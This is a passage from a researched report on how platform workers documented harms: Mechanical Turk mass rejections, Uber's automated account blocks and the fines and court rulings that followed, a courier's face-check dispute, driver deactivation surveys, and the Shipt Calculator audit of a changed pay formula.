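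They also tested whether workers acted on the reviews. They created 36 fictitious clients and gave 12 of them good reviews and 12 bad ones, copied from real reviews on the site, and left the other 12 with none. The clients took turns, an hour each over three days, offering 20 cents to anyone who would pick out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Compared with the badly reviewed clients, the well-reviewed ones received work 84% faster and the unreviewed ones 36% faster. The quality of the work was about the same. The researchers estimated that a badly reviewed client would have had to pay 59 cents to attract workers as quickly as a well-reviewed one paying 20.

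Two hundred or more planted reviews misled workers for more than two and a half days. On the third afternoon, a worker posted a list of the 24 reviewed clients on Reddit, pointed out how alike they were and suggested that someone had faked the reviews. About an hour later, the researchers contacted the worker and told a group of concerned workers that everyone would get paid. Silberman and Irani call the experiment "ethically fraught but instructive".

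### From warnings to a campaign

By 2019 workers had been using the reviews to warn each other for ten years, and Irani had concluded that Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the harms described in them. Volunteers were burning out. Irani raised a grant that helped workers begin to take over Turkopticon and turn it into an advocacy group. In 2020 the group surveyed workers about which problems to tackle, and a large majority of those who answered agreed that "mass rejections", in which a client rejects all or most of a batch, were unfair and had to stop.

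In their 2021 petition, they accepted that some people submit bad work and that clients should be able to reject it. They asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from a client who rejected everything could count against a worker, and suggested 10 a day. If the 57 rejections in the example above came on one day, that limit would have kept the worker at 99.3%. A few thousand people signed. Amazon met the organisers during a three-year campaign but made no commitment.

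In 2022 a client called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. The unpaid wages came to only about $700, but every rejection lowered a worker's approval rate. According to the organisers, Amazon's representatives told them six months later that the rejections were unfair and had been caused by an error in the client's code. Amazon still didn't compensate the workers. One representative asked the organisers whether they knew what name AI Insights was now using. An organiser who brought a worker to a meeting after a mass rejection recalled Amazon saying that it could not remove rejections from workers' records.

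The group had more success with individual cases. One worker lost access to her account and earnings for two weeks because Amazon's software had detected her and her son working on the same home network. She appealed and heard nothing. Amazon reinvestigated and admitted the mistake only after Turkopticon took up the case.

In May 2024 the organisers extended their work to data workers on all platforms, since much of the AI data labelling had moved elsewhere. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and announced in late August that it would close the site, giving no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that only some users saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers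 Kauffman encountered heard about it from one another. Kauffman, who had done the work full-time before becoming a Turkopticon organiser, received Amazon's email two days after the news broke, about a month before the site shut.

### What the reviews couldn't change

The earliest complaints on record are the 2008 survey answers, though one worker forum already had a section for praising and shaming clients before Turkopticon existed. The first outside confirmation came seven years later, in November 2015, when Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov released their findings as a working paper. Amazon never changed the rejection rule. Under its *Closure FAQs* (2026), clients had until 30 October, a month after the site closed, to approve or reject work already submitted.

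After the experiment, Amazon began requiring clients to supply a unique tax number, which made it harder for them to escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. This was the closest thing to a reform, but Benson and colleagues don't connect it to workers' complaints.

Reviews protected only the workers who read them. When Benson and colleagues asked 100 workers how they judged unfamiliar clients, 55 mentioned Turkopticon. They also studied seven crashes of the site, which lasted about ten hours on average. During the crashes, little-known clients with good ratings lost workers, while well-known clients gained them. Badly rated clients were barely affected, presumably because the people working for them had never used the site. These clients could keep using those workers and wait longer for the results.

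The tool may even have made it easier for Amazon to do nothing. Its founders had hoped it would embarrass the company into building its own rating system, which could have shown how often each client rejected work. Instead, according to Turkopticon, Amazon executives said that "the community handles the problems".

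## Account blocks at Uber: fraud flags, low ratings and face checks

Mechanical Turk workers could avoid a client with bad reviews, but Uber drivers can't protect themselves this way, because Uber both sends them passengers and decides whether they may work. When Uber closes an account, many drivers find out only when they open the app to start work and can't get in.

Three kinds of account block at Uber have led to well-documented disputes in Europe. Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, closed the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, and locked out a courier whose selfies failed a face check. The workers knew immediately that they had lost their work, but people outside Uber needed years to find out how the company had reached its decisions, and in the face-check case they never fully did.

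### Blocks without a human decision

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them, and closed accounts before anyone at the company had looked at the case. The European Data Protection Board outlines the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

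Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspicious behaviour included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both are hard to judge from a trip record. A driver may take a longer route because a road is closed or the passenger asks for it. The data doesn't include a driver's intentions, so software can only infer them from actions such as cancelling, whereas a person could have phoned the driver and asked.

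Low customer ratings also led to temporary blocks. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently.

The GDPR doesn't stop a company from scoring or dismissing its drivers (PPC Land, 2026), but Uber broke Article 22, the rule on solely automated decisions, because software alone cut off people's earnings. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. Drivers who received a message that their account was closed therefore couldn't tell whether anyone had read the file.

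Sometimes Uber's own staff couldn't explain a flag. *Gig workers pay a human price for being managed by algorithms* (Brancaccio and Conlon, 2021) describes how Uber warned Alexandru, a driver in London, that it would ban his account for "fraudulent behavior". The staff he reached by phone didn't understand why the system had flagged him and asked him what he had done wrong. He then used data protection law to demand his data and an explanation. Three months after he first contacted Uber, the company apologised and said it had sent the warnings in error.

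Brancaccio and Conlon heard the story from James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps gig workers get their data. Farrar's organisation had chosen the case for a campaigning report, so it may not be typical, but Uber's apology leaves little doubt about the error. Farrar thought Alexandru was lucky to get a call, because he said many suspended workers hear nothing until a dismissal message arrives about three weeks later.

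Farrar also said that Ola, another ride-hailing company, kept a "fraud probability score" on each driver. According to Farrar, when Worker Info Exchange challenged Ola in court, the company described fraud as a driver's tendency to break its rules, which it wouldn't disclose. Farrar was on the opposing side of the lawsuit, but if this account is accurate, a driver with a high score may have done nothing that most people would call fraud.

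### One complaint, three fines

The AP's case began in France, where 171 Uber drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped them seek data about the automated decisions that affected their work. In 2020 LDH filed a single complaint on behalf of all the drivers with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and added to it in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered, among other things, the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and the automatic disconnection of drivers.

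When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European base leads the investigation. Uber's base is in the Netherlands, so the CNIL forwarded the complaint to the AP. The AP began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and issued a separate fine for each part of the complaint.

| Fine | Date of decision | Breach |
|---|---|---|
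| €10 million | 11 December 2023 | Failing to inform drivers properly about their data |
| €290 million | 22 July 2024 | Sending drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards |
| €824.99 million | 17 August 2026 | Blocking accounts by software alone, and telling drivers too little about it |

The AP announced each fine days or weeks after deciding on it, so some reports date the €10 million fine to January 2024. The AP had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, before the French complaint.

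Uber received the €10 million fine, the smallest of the three, because it was unclear about how long it kept drivers' data and obstructed their requests to access it, according to PPC Land. Drivers need this data to check what happened to them and challenge a block.

The complaint also covered data transfers, which no driver could have noticed on a phone screen. EU law allows a company to send personal data to another country only if the EU has judged that country's protections adequate or the company uses an approved safeguard, such as standard contract terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected to the €290 million fine, arguing that businesses couldn't stop sending data for three years while governments worked out new rules after a 2020 EU court ruling (Fortune, 2024). This is a reasonable objection to the transfer rules, but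 it has no bearing on the blocks.

The blocks were what cost drivers their income, and the AP ruled on them last, about six years after LDH had filed the complaint.

The size of the last fine is a poor guide to how many drivers lost work, because the AP calculated it as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover. The fine was about 1.85% of the 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%. The AP hasn't published the number of drivers affected. The fine doesn't compensate them, but PersonalData.io told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to win compensation for the blocks. That action is separate from the 2026 collective claim over Uber's pay system.

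### Uber's answers

Uber appealed against the fine, which it called disproportionate. It also told Vimal (2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*) that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It said it now has human reviews and that drivers can appeal if they think Uber has made a mistake.

The AP agrees that Uber has stopped the violations. This may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it doesn't change what happened to the drivers. The incidents continued into 2022, after the AP had opened its investigation.

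Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it didn't permanently close accounts over suspected fraud without human review. It also denied ever having automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with persistently low ratings. Uber's internal records should show which claim is correct.

The company also argued that few drivers were affected, because low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That number covers one of the five years and leaves out the fraud suspensions, which the AP also found unlawful. But if it is right, permanent dismissal for a low rating was rare, and most of the harm probably came from temporary blocks, which can be serious even when short for someone who needs next week's earnings to pay the rent.

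The fine may still be reduced. According to an analysis from May 2026 cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. Uber is also still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024.

### The reviewers in Kraków

While the regulators worked on the French complaint, drivers accused of fraud took Uber to court in Amsterdam, supported by Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union. The case depended largely on whether a person had meaningfully taken part in the decision to dismiss the drivers. When the case began, the law firm Ropes & Gray noted that Uber had told the BBC it closed drivers' accounts only after a specialist team had reviewed them manually.

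Four drivers brought the case, three from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber had told each of them that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the four messages didn't say what the driver had supposedly done.

Uber described a two-stage process. Fraud-detection software applied dozens of rules and flagged suspicious accounts, then two members of a risk team in Kraków, Poland, looked at each flag. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output, and they closed the account only if both agreed.

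The Amsterdam district court accepted this description in March 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) links the outcome to a rule of Dutch civil procedure under which judges treat a statement as established if the other side doesn't properly contest it. The drivers had little evidence to contest Uber's account because they had no access to the risk team's files.

In April 2021 the same court published a ruling that ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, five British and one Dutch, within a week, because it considered their dismissals solely automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber also had to pay €3,536.89 in costs. This default judgment is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions, because Uber had not defended the case, so the court didn't test the drivers' claims against the company's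 evidence.

The most important ruling came on 4 April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the case of the four drivers. The judges wanted proof that the human review had influenced the result, but they had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had ever talked to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, they concluded that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court held that Uber had dismissed three of the drivers by automated means alone, in breach of Article 22.

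The court rejected the remaining driver's claim. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. That one interview seems to have made much of the difference between a lawful process and an unlawful one.

The court ruled on how Uber had made the decisions, not on whether any of the drivers had committed fraud, but the drivers' suspicion about the process was right in three cases out of four. During the period the court examined, Uber's privacy notice mentioned automated decision-making and gave the deactivation of users for fraud as an example.

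The AP's finding on fraud concerned the temporary blocks, which Uber's software imposed automatically. In its 2026 defence, Uber said that people reviewed any permanent closure for fraud. The Court of Appeal had already examined that review in these four cases and accepted it in only one.

### Trade secrets and a daily penalty

The four drivers had also asked Uber to explain the logic behind their dismissals. Uber refused, arguing that the information would help fraudsters get around its checks and competitors copy them. The concern about fraud is reasonable, because anti-fraud systems work less well when people know exactly what triggers them.

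The Court of Appeal still rejected Uber's refusal. The judges held that the GDPR's exception applies to a person's right to a copy of their data, not to the right to know about automated decisions. Uber also hadn't argued that refusing everything was necessary and proportionate. The judges ordered it to give the three drivers enough information to understand why it had dismissed them, including the factors it had used and roughly how much weight it gave each, but didn't require it to publish its fraud rules.

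Six months later, two of the drivers were back in court because Uber hadn't complied. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the company had given more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing useful about the automated part. Uber also repeated its argument that the decisions hadn't been automated.

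On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to cap the penalty, which would keep growing until Uber complied, and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. ADCU supported the drivers, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports the same finding and penalty.

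The drivers needed one court ruling to establish that software had dismissed them and another to make Uber tell them why. Few people who lose a driving job could afford this litigation without the backing of a union and a non-profit.

### A courier whose face hadn't changed

Pa Edrissa Manjang started delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To get work, couriers had to take a selfie when the app prompted them. Microsoft software compared it with the photo on file to check that the account holder was making the deliveries. Farrar said that Uber had introduced face recognition for its London drivers as a condition of renewing its licence there.

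The app began prompting Manjang for selfies more often, and kept prompting him for new ones because it didn't recognise him. The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* reports that Manjang, who is Black, said his appearance hadn't changed. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform. His lawyers, Bates Wells, say the company told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos.

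In October 2021 he filed a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation with an employment tribunal. Indirect discrimination means that a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. ADCU and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, paid for the case. The union argued that the number of selfies Uber Eats had demanded amounted to racial harassment.

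Uber Eats asked the tribunal to throw the claim out without a full hearing. The judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023, according to *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024). Biometric Update reports that Manjang applied three times to amend his claim because Uber Eats kept revealing more about how its checks worked. It also describes a dispute over human review much like the one in Amsterdam. Uber Eats said that people took part in its checks, and Manjang said that nobody had taken part in his.

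In March 2024 the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum while the case was still at its preliminary stage. Uber Eats had reinstated Manjang by then, and he continued to work for it.

Before Manjang's case, researchers had published evidence that face recognition can work worse for people with darker skin, and Microsoft had admitted that its software was less accurate for ethnic minorities, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver after its AI facial recognition tool discriminated against*. Farrar cited an MIT study in which a Microsoft product failed for 12% of people of colour and 20% of women of colour. That study, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, tested whether software could tell a person's gender from a photo. Uber's check compared two photos to see whether they showed the same person, so the study's percentages can't be applied to it. They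 were still a good reason for Uber to test the check carefully on its own couriers.

Manjang first noticed a failure in one particular system. He knew he was the person in the photos and looked the same as before, so he could tell the "mismatches" were false. He also knew their consequences, which no laboratory study could have shown. Anyone at Uber Eats who compared his selfies with the photo on file could presumably have seen that they showed the same man, so his doubts about the human review were reasonable.

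Manjang couldn't establish by himself why he had failed the face check. A bug can also produce false failures, as happened with Glovo's face check in Italy. Showing racial bias would require comparing how often the check wrongly rejects couriers of different ethnic groups. The reports ADCU collects from workers who lost their accounts after a false mismatch can show that Manjang wasn't alone, but they don't include the couriers who passed. Uber Eats held the results of all the checks, but the case settled before the tribunal could examine them, so the discrimination claim remains plausible but unproven.

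### What deactivated drivers report

Campaign groups in the United States have surveyed drivers to find out how common such blocks are. The largest survey is in *Fired by An App* (2023), which Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organisation, produced with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group. It took place in 2022 and covered 810 people who had driven for Uber or Lyft in California. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 people in Texas who worked for ride-hailing and delivery platforms.

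Two other surveys focused on drivers who had lost their accounts. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF) surveyed 341 drivers in New York, and Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* covers 727 drivers across the country.

| Survey | Lost their accounts, at least temporarily | Received no reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rideshare Drivers United (California) | 66% of 810 | 30% | 10% of deactivated Uber drivers won an appeal |
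| Human Rights Watch (Texas) | 40 of 127 | a third | Nearly half said the company had cleared them |
| AALDEF (New York) | all | – | 95% of the 154 who appealed to Uber remained locked out |
| Action Center on Race and the Economy (US) | all | 15% | – |

The share of drivers who lost their accounts is the least reliable of these results. Rideshare Drivers United recruited respondents through its members, their contacts and Facebook advertisements, and it acknowledges that drivers who wanted to describe a deactivation may have been more likely to respond. The Californian figure is more than three times the ILO's 19% for taxi drivers. Some of that gap is very likely due to self-selection, though some may arise because the ILO surveyed drivers in other countries.

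The Human Rights Watch survey had similar problems. Of the 476 people who answered at least one question, Human Rights Watch kept 127 after removing ineligible, duplicate and fraudulent responses and some outliers. It presents the results as indicative and warns against generalising from them. Rideshare Drivers United also found the participants for this survey, by hiring local workers to recruit them, so the two surveys aren't entirely independent evidence.

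Self-selection distorts the drivers' answers about reasons less, because drivers who received no explanation have no obvious reason to be much more eager to respond than those who did. Even so, the share who received none ranges from 15% to about a third. Even 15% would mean that roughly one deactivated driver in seven had nothing specific to appeal against. James Jordan, a driver in Los Angeles County, told Rideshare Drivers United that he learned the reason for his deactivation only when he went to small claims court. Passengers had complained about him, and nobody had taken up his offer of dashcam footage.

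Customer complaints were the most common explanation drivers in California received for being deactivated, and Futurism reports the same for the national survey. A driver with thousands of good ratings can lose the account over one complaint. Only 10% of the Californians who knew the reason said it was a low rating. The deactivated Uber drivers reported an average rating of 4.8 out of 5, above the 4.6 at which Rideshare Drivers United thinks the risk of deactivation begins. Uber's European figure of 126 also suggests that low ratings caused few permanent closures.

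Uber, by contrast, says on its website that background checks are the most common reason drivers can't get into their accounts, and calls the review process "human-led", according to Bienasz. The two explanations could both be true, since Uber may be counting new drivers who fail a check before they have done much driving, while the Californians who lost their accounts had worked for Uber for four and a half years on average. In slides for the state of Minnesota, Uber (2023) also promised not to ban anyone over a safety report without human review. That promise covers only bans over safety reports, so it doesn't rule out automatic suspensions.

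In California, 69% of drivers of colour had lost their accounts at some point, compared with 57% of white drivers. Among drivers who spoke no English, the figure was 86%. The survey can't separate the effect of passengers' prejudice from differences in language, hours or who chose to respond. But there is a fairly clear way that prejudice can lead to blocks, through passengers' complaints. Derwin, a Black driver in Fresno, cancelled two rides after passengers made racist remarks to him. The passengers complained, and each time he couldn't get into the app the next day.

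### Who gets an account back

The reinstatement figures seem to contradict each other mostly because the groups counted different people. Most of AALDEF's respondents were still locked out when they answered, and a driver who got an account back after two days had less reason to take part. Uber and Lyft both disputed the survey's results. A Lyft spokesperson told Work-Bites (*NYC App-Based Drivers*) that the survey "isn't grounded in reality" and that unnecessary deactivations hurt Lyft's business.

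The Independent Drivers Guild, which is partly funded by Uber and helps drivers with appeals, gave a far higher figure in Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, saying it had got 4,000 drivers reinstated, or 90% of the cases it had opened. But the guild chooses which cases to open, and the review panel it set up with Uber excludes drivers accused of theft or assault. The rate for all blocked drivers is probably between 5% and 90%. Uber could calculate the exact rate from its own records.

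Companies cleared nearly half of Human Rights Watch's deactivated respondents, which the organization takes as a sign of a high error rate. But that was fewer than 20 people, who worked for several companies. The individual stories are better evidence, because some workers had kept records.

Lucy M., a courier for the Texan delivery company Favor, lost her account in November 2020 because Favor believed she hadn't completed a delivery. She sent photos and location data to prove that she had, and got the account back after a week. By then she had fallen behind on her rent.

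In the same month, the grocery delivery company Shipt told Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the company's online course on punctuality anyway, because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more to get back in.

Shipt's records would show that a worker was late, took a course and returned. Appeal statistics don't include errors of this kind, so a company that studied its successful appeals would still underestimate how often its software was wrong.

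California has required an appeals process since voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020, a law that the platforms wrote and paid to promote. On 20 April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber, alleging that the company had ignored this requirement (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). Seattle and the EU have also adopted, or are introducing, appeal rights.

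### The three dates

| | First complaint on record | First outside confirmation | First change by Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocks | 2020, LDH's complaint to the CNIL | 17 August 2026, the AP's decision | Undated; the incidents end in 2022 |
| Dismissals for fraud | Before the March 2021 ruling | 4 April 2023, the Court of Appeal's ruling | None by 5 October 2023, according to the district court |
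| Failed face checks | October 2021, Manjang's claim | None; the parties settled in March 2024 | Manjang's reinstatement, before the settlement |

Drivers were the first people outside Uber to notice the automatic blocks, but Uber already knew about them because it had set up its software to make these decisions. In Manjang's case, by contrast, Uber Eats may not have known that its check was rejecting genuine photos until he objected.

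The automatic blocks are also the only case in which the company changed its practice before an outside body had confirmed the harm. The French complaint, the investigation or the first court cases may have prompted the change, but Uber has said only that it dropped the policies years ago.

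## Shipt's new pay formula: a check built from workers' receipts

Unlike the blocked Uber drivers, workers at the grocery delivery company Shipt had a rare chance to check a suspected harm themselves. Shipt had paid them by a published formula. When it switched them to an undisclosed one in 2020, anyone with a record of their orders could calculate what the old formula would have paid.

Shipt, which belongs to the retailer Target, calls its workers shoppers. They collect groceries from shop shelves and drive them to customers' homes. Under the old formula, they earned $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so $50 of groceries paid $8.75 before the tip. The new model, which shoppers called V2, gave them an estimated pay range for each order, and Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that Shipt guaranteed only the lower end. Shipt said pay under the model depended on driving time, the number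 of items, busy shopping hours and location, but it wouldn't say how much each counted.

Shipt had a reasonable argument for the change, which a spokesperson made to Gizmodo, a technology news site. A commission pays the same for three expensive items as for 100 cheap ones with the same total price, although the 100 items take much longer to collect.

### Complaints before the data

Shipt brought the new model to Kalamazoo, Michigan, on 20 January 2020, when it was already in use in Seattle and New York City. Shoppers in Kalamazoo were complaining within weeks. Gizmodo reviewed the earnings of one who had made over $530 in the week before the change and over $150 less in the week after, with the same number of orders. Pay fell by about 28%, but some of that could have come from smaller orders, which also paid less under the old formula. Another shopper said pay had fallen by 40 or 50%, and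 one was sure that "every single person is losing money". A thread on a shoppers' forum asking Shipt not to introduce the new pay scale nationwide drew more comments than any other in the site's history.

Shipt controlled the largest forum where its shoppers could compare experiences, a Facebook group with more than 100,000 members. According to Vice's *Target's Delivery App Workers Describe a Culture of Retaliation and Fear*, moderators picked by the company often removed critical posts. They also closed the comments under an announcement of Shipt's new logo after a shopper used them to ask about pay and tips. Another shopper, who had criticised the logo, lost their account the same day and got it back only after threatening a lawsuit. Shipt told that shopper the deactivation had been a mistake, and told Vice that it didn't deactivate people over feedback that followed its guidelines. Still,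 many shoppers would have hesitated to discuss their pay there under their own names.

Some of the orders that shoppers shared with reporters offered far less than the old formula would have paid. A 181-item order in Palm Springs, California, paid $12.68, compared with $44.19 under the old formula. Another order was for 1,400 items, mostly toiletries and cleaning products, which Gizmodo valued at over $3,600. Shipt estimated the pay at $15–20, while the old formula would have paid at least $275. Nobody took the order, and Shipt called it an outlier. These cases show that the new formula could set pay far too low, but not how often it did, since shoppers were probably less likely to send reporters orders that paid slightly more than expected.

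Shipt, for its part, said that pay had stayed consistent overall and was slightly higher in some markets. No shopper could test this alone.

### How the Shipt Calculator worked

After the pay change, Willy Solis, a Shipt shopper in Denton, Texas, talked to more than 600 other shoppers in two weeks, according to Michigan Public's *How The Pandemic Turned An Introvert Into A Voice For Gig Workers* (2020), and became the best-known organiser of the protests. The Shipt app showed past orders but could not export them, so organisers asked shoppers for screenshots of their order histories and typed each order into a spreadsheet. Some shoppers had hundreds of orders, which took hours to copy out, and the organisers had no time to give each person their own results.

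In the summer of 2020 the organisers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers' campaigns, began working with Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT. Calacci offered to build either a website or a text-message service. The organisers strongly preferred text messages, because many platform workers don't own a desktop computer. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the resulting tool, the Shipt Calculator:

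1. A shopper texted the Calculator's number and named the area they worked in.
2. They sent screenshots of their order history, each showing several orders.
3. Text-recognition software read the value, pay, tip and date of each order, and the shopper got a message confirming this.
4. The software worked out what the old formula would have paid for each order. If the result matched the actual pay, it labelled the order as old. If not, it labelled it as new.
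5. After sending ten orders, the shopper could text "PAY" to see their average pay, how many of their orders fell under the new formula, and what the old one would have paid.

Step 4 was necessary because the app didn't show which formula Shipt had used. Shoppers could also text "DELETE" to erase everything they had sent, a sensible precaution for people who feared losing their accounts.

Workers need only a phone to take a screenshot. Those in Europe can also demand records like these through data access requests, which were the basis of the Uber audit in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. US drivers later donated trip data through *FairFare*.

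Calacci and Pentland give a few examples of the orders they collected. The old-formula column below applies the published rule to three of them.

| Value of order | Old formula | Actual pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170.03 | $17.75 | $17.75 | none |
| $187.55 | $19.07 | $14.00 | −$5.07 |
| $317.30 | $28.80 | $25.52 | −$3.28 |

A shopper delivered the second order on 28 September 2020. Under the old formula, the shopper would have earned a 7.5% commission on $187.55, or $14.07, plus a $5 flat fee, for a total of $19.07. Shipt paid $14.00, about 27% less. The customer tipped $21.05, more than Shipt paid. Nobody outside Shipt can calculate pay under the new formula, because that would require the driving time, the item count and the weight given to each.

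The method compares each order with itself, which avoids the problem with comparing the Kalamazoo shopper's two weeks. The result doesn't depend on whether customers bought less that week or whether Shipt introduced the new model in poorer areas first.

### What the orders showed

Coworker.org published the first results on 15 October 2020 in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. It reported that 41% of shoppers in the database were earning an average of 11% less per order than they would have under the old formula. Coworker.org counted 6,503 records from 213 shoppers. Calacci's *Bargaining with the algorithm* gives the same findings but counts 3,475 orders from 94 shoppers since 20 August, when a version of the tool without its early bugs came out.

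For the 2022 paper, Calacci and Pentland started with 5,684 orders from 201 shoppers. They removed orders whose figures didn't add up, some unusually large orders, and shoppers who had sent fewer than ten orders. This left 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers, and Shipt had used the new formula for 3,119 of those orders. Again about 41% of the shoppers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%.

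Nearly a third earned more, and the average shopper gained $0.57 per order. The gains were larger than the losses, so the average rose even though more people lost than gained. Calacci and Pentland couldn't tell which kinds of shoppers gained, because they found no pattern by state and the screenshots didn't include anything else about the shoppers.

From August to October, shoppers who earned less under the new formula did so week after week. In the October report, Calacci argued that if Shipt's software were simply bad at estimating effort, its errors should have fallen on everyone about equally. This is a good argument against random error, but it doesn't show that the formula was unfair. Even if the formula measured effort perfectly, a shopper who had learned to pick expensive orders that were quick to collect would earn less every week than before.

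Some of the other findings are weaker. According to the October report, the share of shoppers earning less had risen to 60% in the latest week, and Coworker.org suggested Shipt might be adjusting the formula downwards, but one week of data from a small group can't establish a trend. Calacci and Pentland also estimated that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. They counted each shift from the first delivery of the day to the last, which can include breaks and work for other apps but leaves out time spent on the first order.

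### Shipt's reply

Shipt's main claim, that average pay had held steady, agrees with the data, as Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* pointed out at the time. But an average can stay the same while some people's pay falls and others' rises, and the shoppers had been complaining about their own pay. The shopper who thought that everybody was losing money was wrong, at least about the people who used the Calculator.

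The company also told Modern Retail, in *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights* (2020), that the study seemed to come from "a very small number of self-identified individuals". The 140 shoppers in the later paper were less than 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 on the platform. The problem is that these shoppers chose to take part, rather than how few they were, since a random sample of 140 would still be accurate to within about eight percentage points.

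A Shipt spokesperson also defended the formula in Vice's *Target's Delivery App Workers to Be Paid by a Blackbox Algorithm Nationwide*, saying that more shoppers were signing up for shifts every week in markets that had switched to it over the summer. This is weak evidence about pay, because millions of Americans had lost their jobs in the pandemic, Shipt was recruiting heavily, and people who earn less per order may work more to make up for it.

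Shipt had the value and pay of every order, so it could have run Calacci's comparison for all its shoppers and published the share who earned less under the new formula. In its public replies, the company mentioned only overall pay.

### The limits of a screenshot

Organisers recruited shoppers through social media and worker forums, and presented the Calculator as part of their campaign. The tool's page, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*, said that the new formula "often pays workers much less", so shoppers who already suspected a cut were probably more likely to send their data. The study shows that nearly 60 participants earned less, but the share among all Shipt shoppers could be well below 41%.

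Missing orders may bias the results the other way, making the new formula look more generous than it was. A screenshot of past work shows only orders the shopper accepted. Joshua Denver, a shopper in Colorado, told Vice that he had begun turning down many orders because they "aren't worth it". Those orders would never appear in the data, and shoppers who quit would have no later orders to record.

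The software also sometimes misread figures. It might drop a digit and turn $16 into $6, which would look like a huge pay cut, so Calacci and Pentland removed records that didn't add up. They also excluded orders worth more than $500 and payments above $55. The order limit would have excluded the Palm Springs order, worth about $522, and probably hid other large cuts. The payment limit may have hidden some large gains.

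Even a perfect set of receipts would show what Shipt paid but not why. Amos Toh, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, asked in Asher-Schapiro's *Rage against the machine* (2020) whether such a drop in pay is "automation gone wrong" or a deliberate attempt to lower wages. To answer that, someone would need to see the formula or the company's internal discussions of it.

### What the organisers won

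After Shipt announced that the new model would spread to at least 38 more areas, shoppers refused orders on 15 July 2020 and again in October. Their main demand was a return to the old formula. Shipt instead finished the nationwide switch on 30 September, two weeks before the first results came out.

They had more success with tips. In April 2020, shoppers reported that they had not received tips customers confirmed paying. Shipt admitted the fault in August, blamed a "system glitch", repaid the money with an extra $5 for each affected shopper, and promised to audit tips every quarter. A missing tip is easier to prove than a pay cut, because the customer can tell the shopper what they paid.

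After shoppers complained, Minnesota's attorney general sued Shipt in 2022 for treating them as contractors instead of employees. The case ended in an $800,000 settlement, described in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Shipt over allegations of misclassification* (2025). Shipt must now keep accurate records of shoppers' earnings for three years and provide weekly pay records on request, so shoppers in Minnesota no longer have to rely on screenshots. Shipt also can't punish shoppers for complaining about working conditions or make them take training courses like the one on punctuality that Sandra C. had to repeat. The announced terms don't require Shipt to disclose its pay formula.

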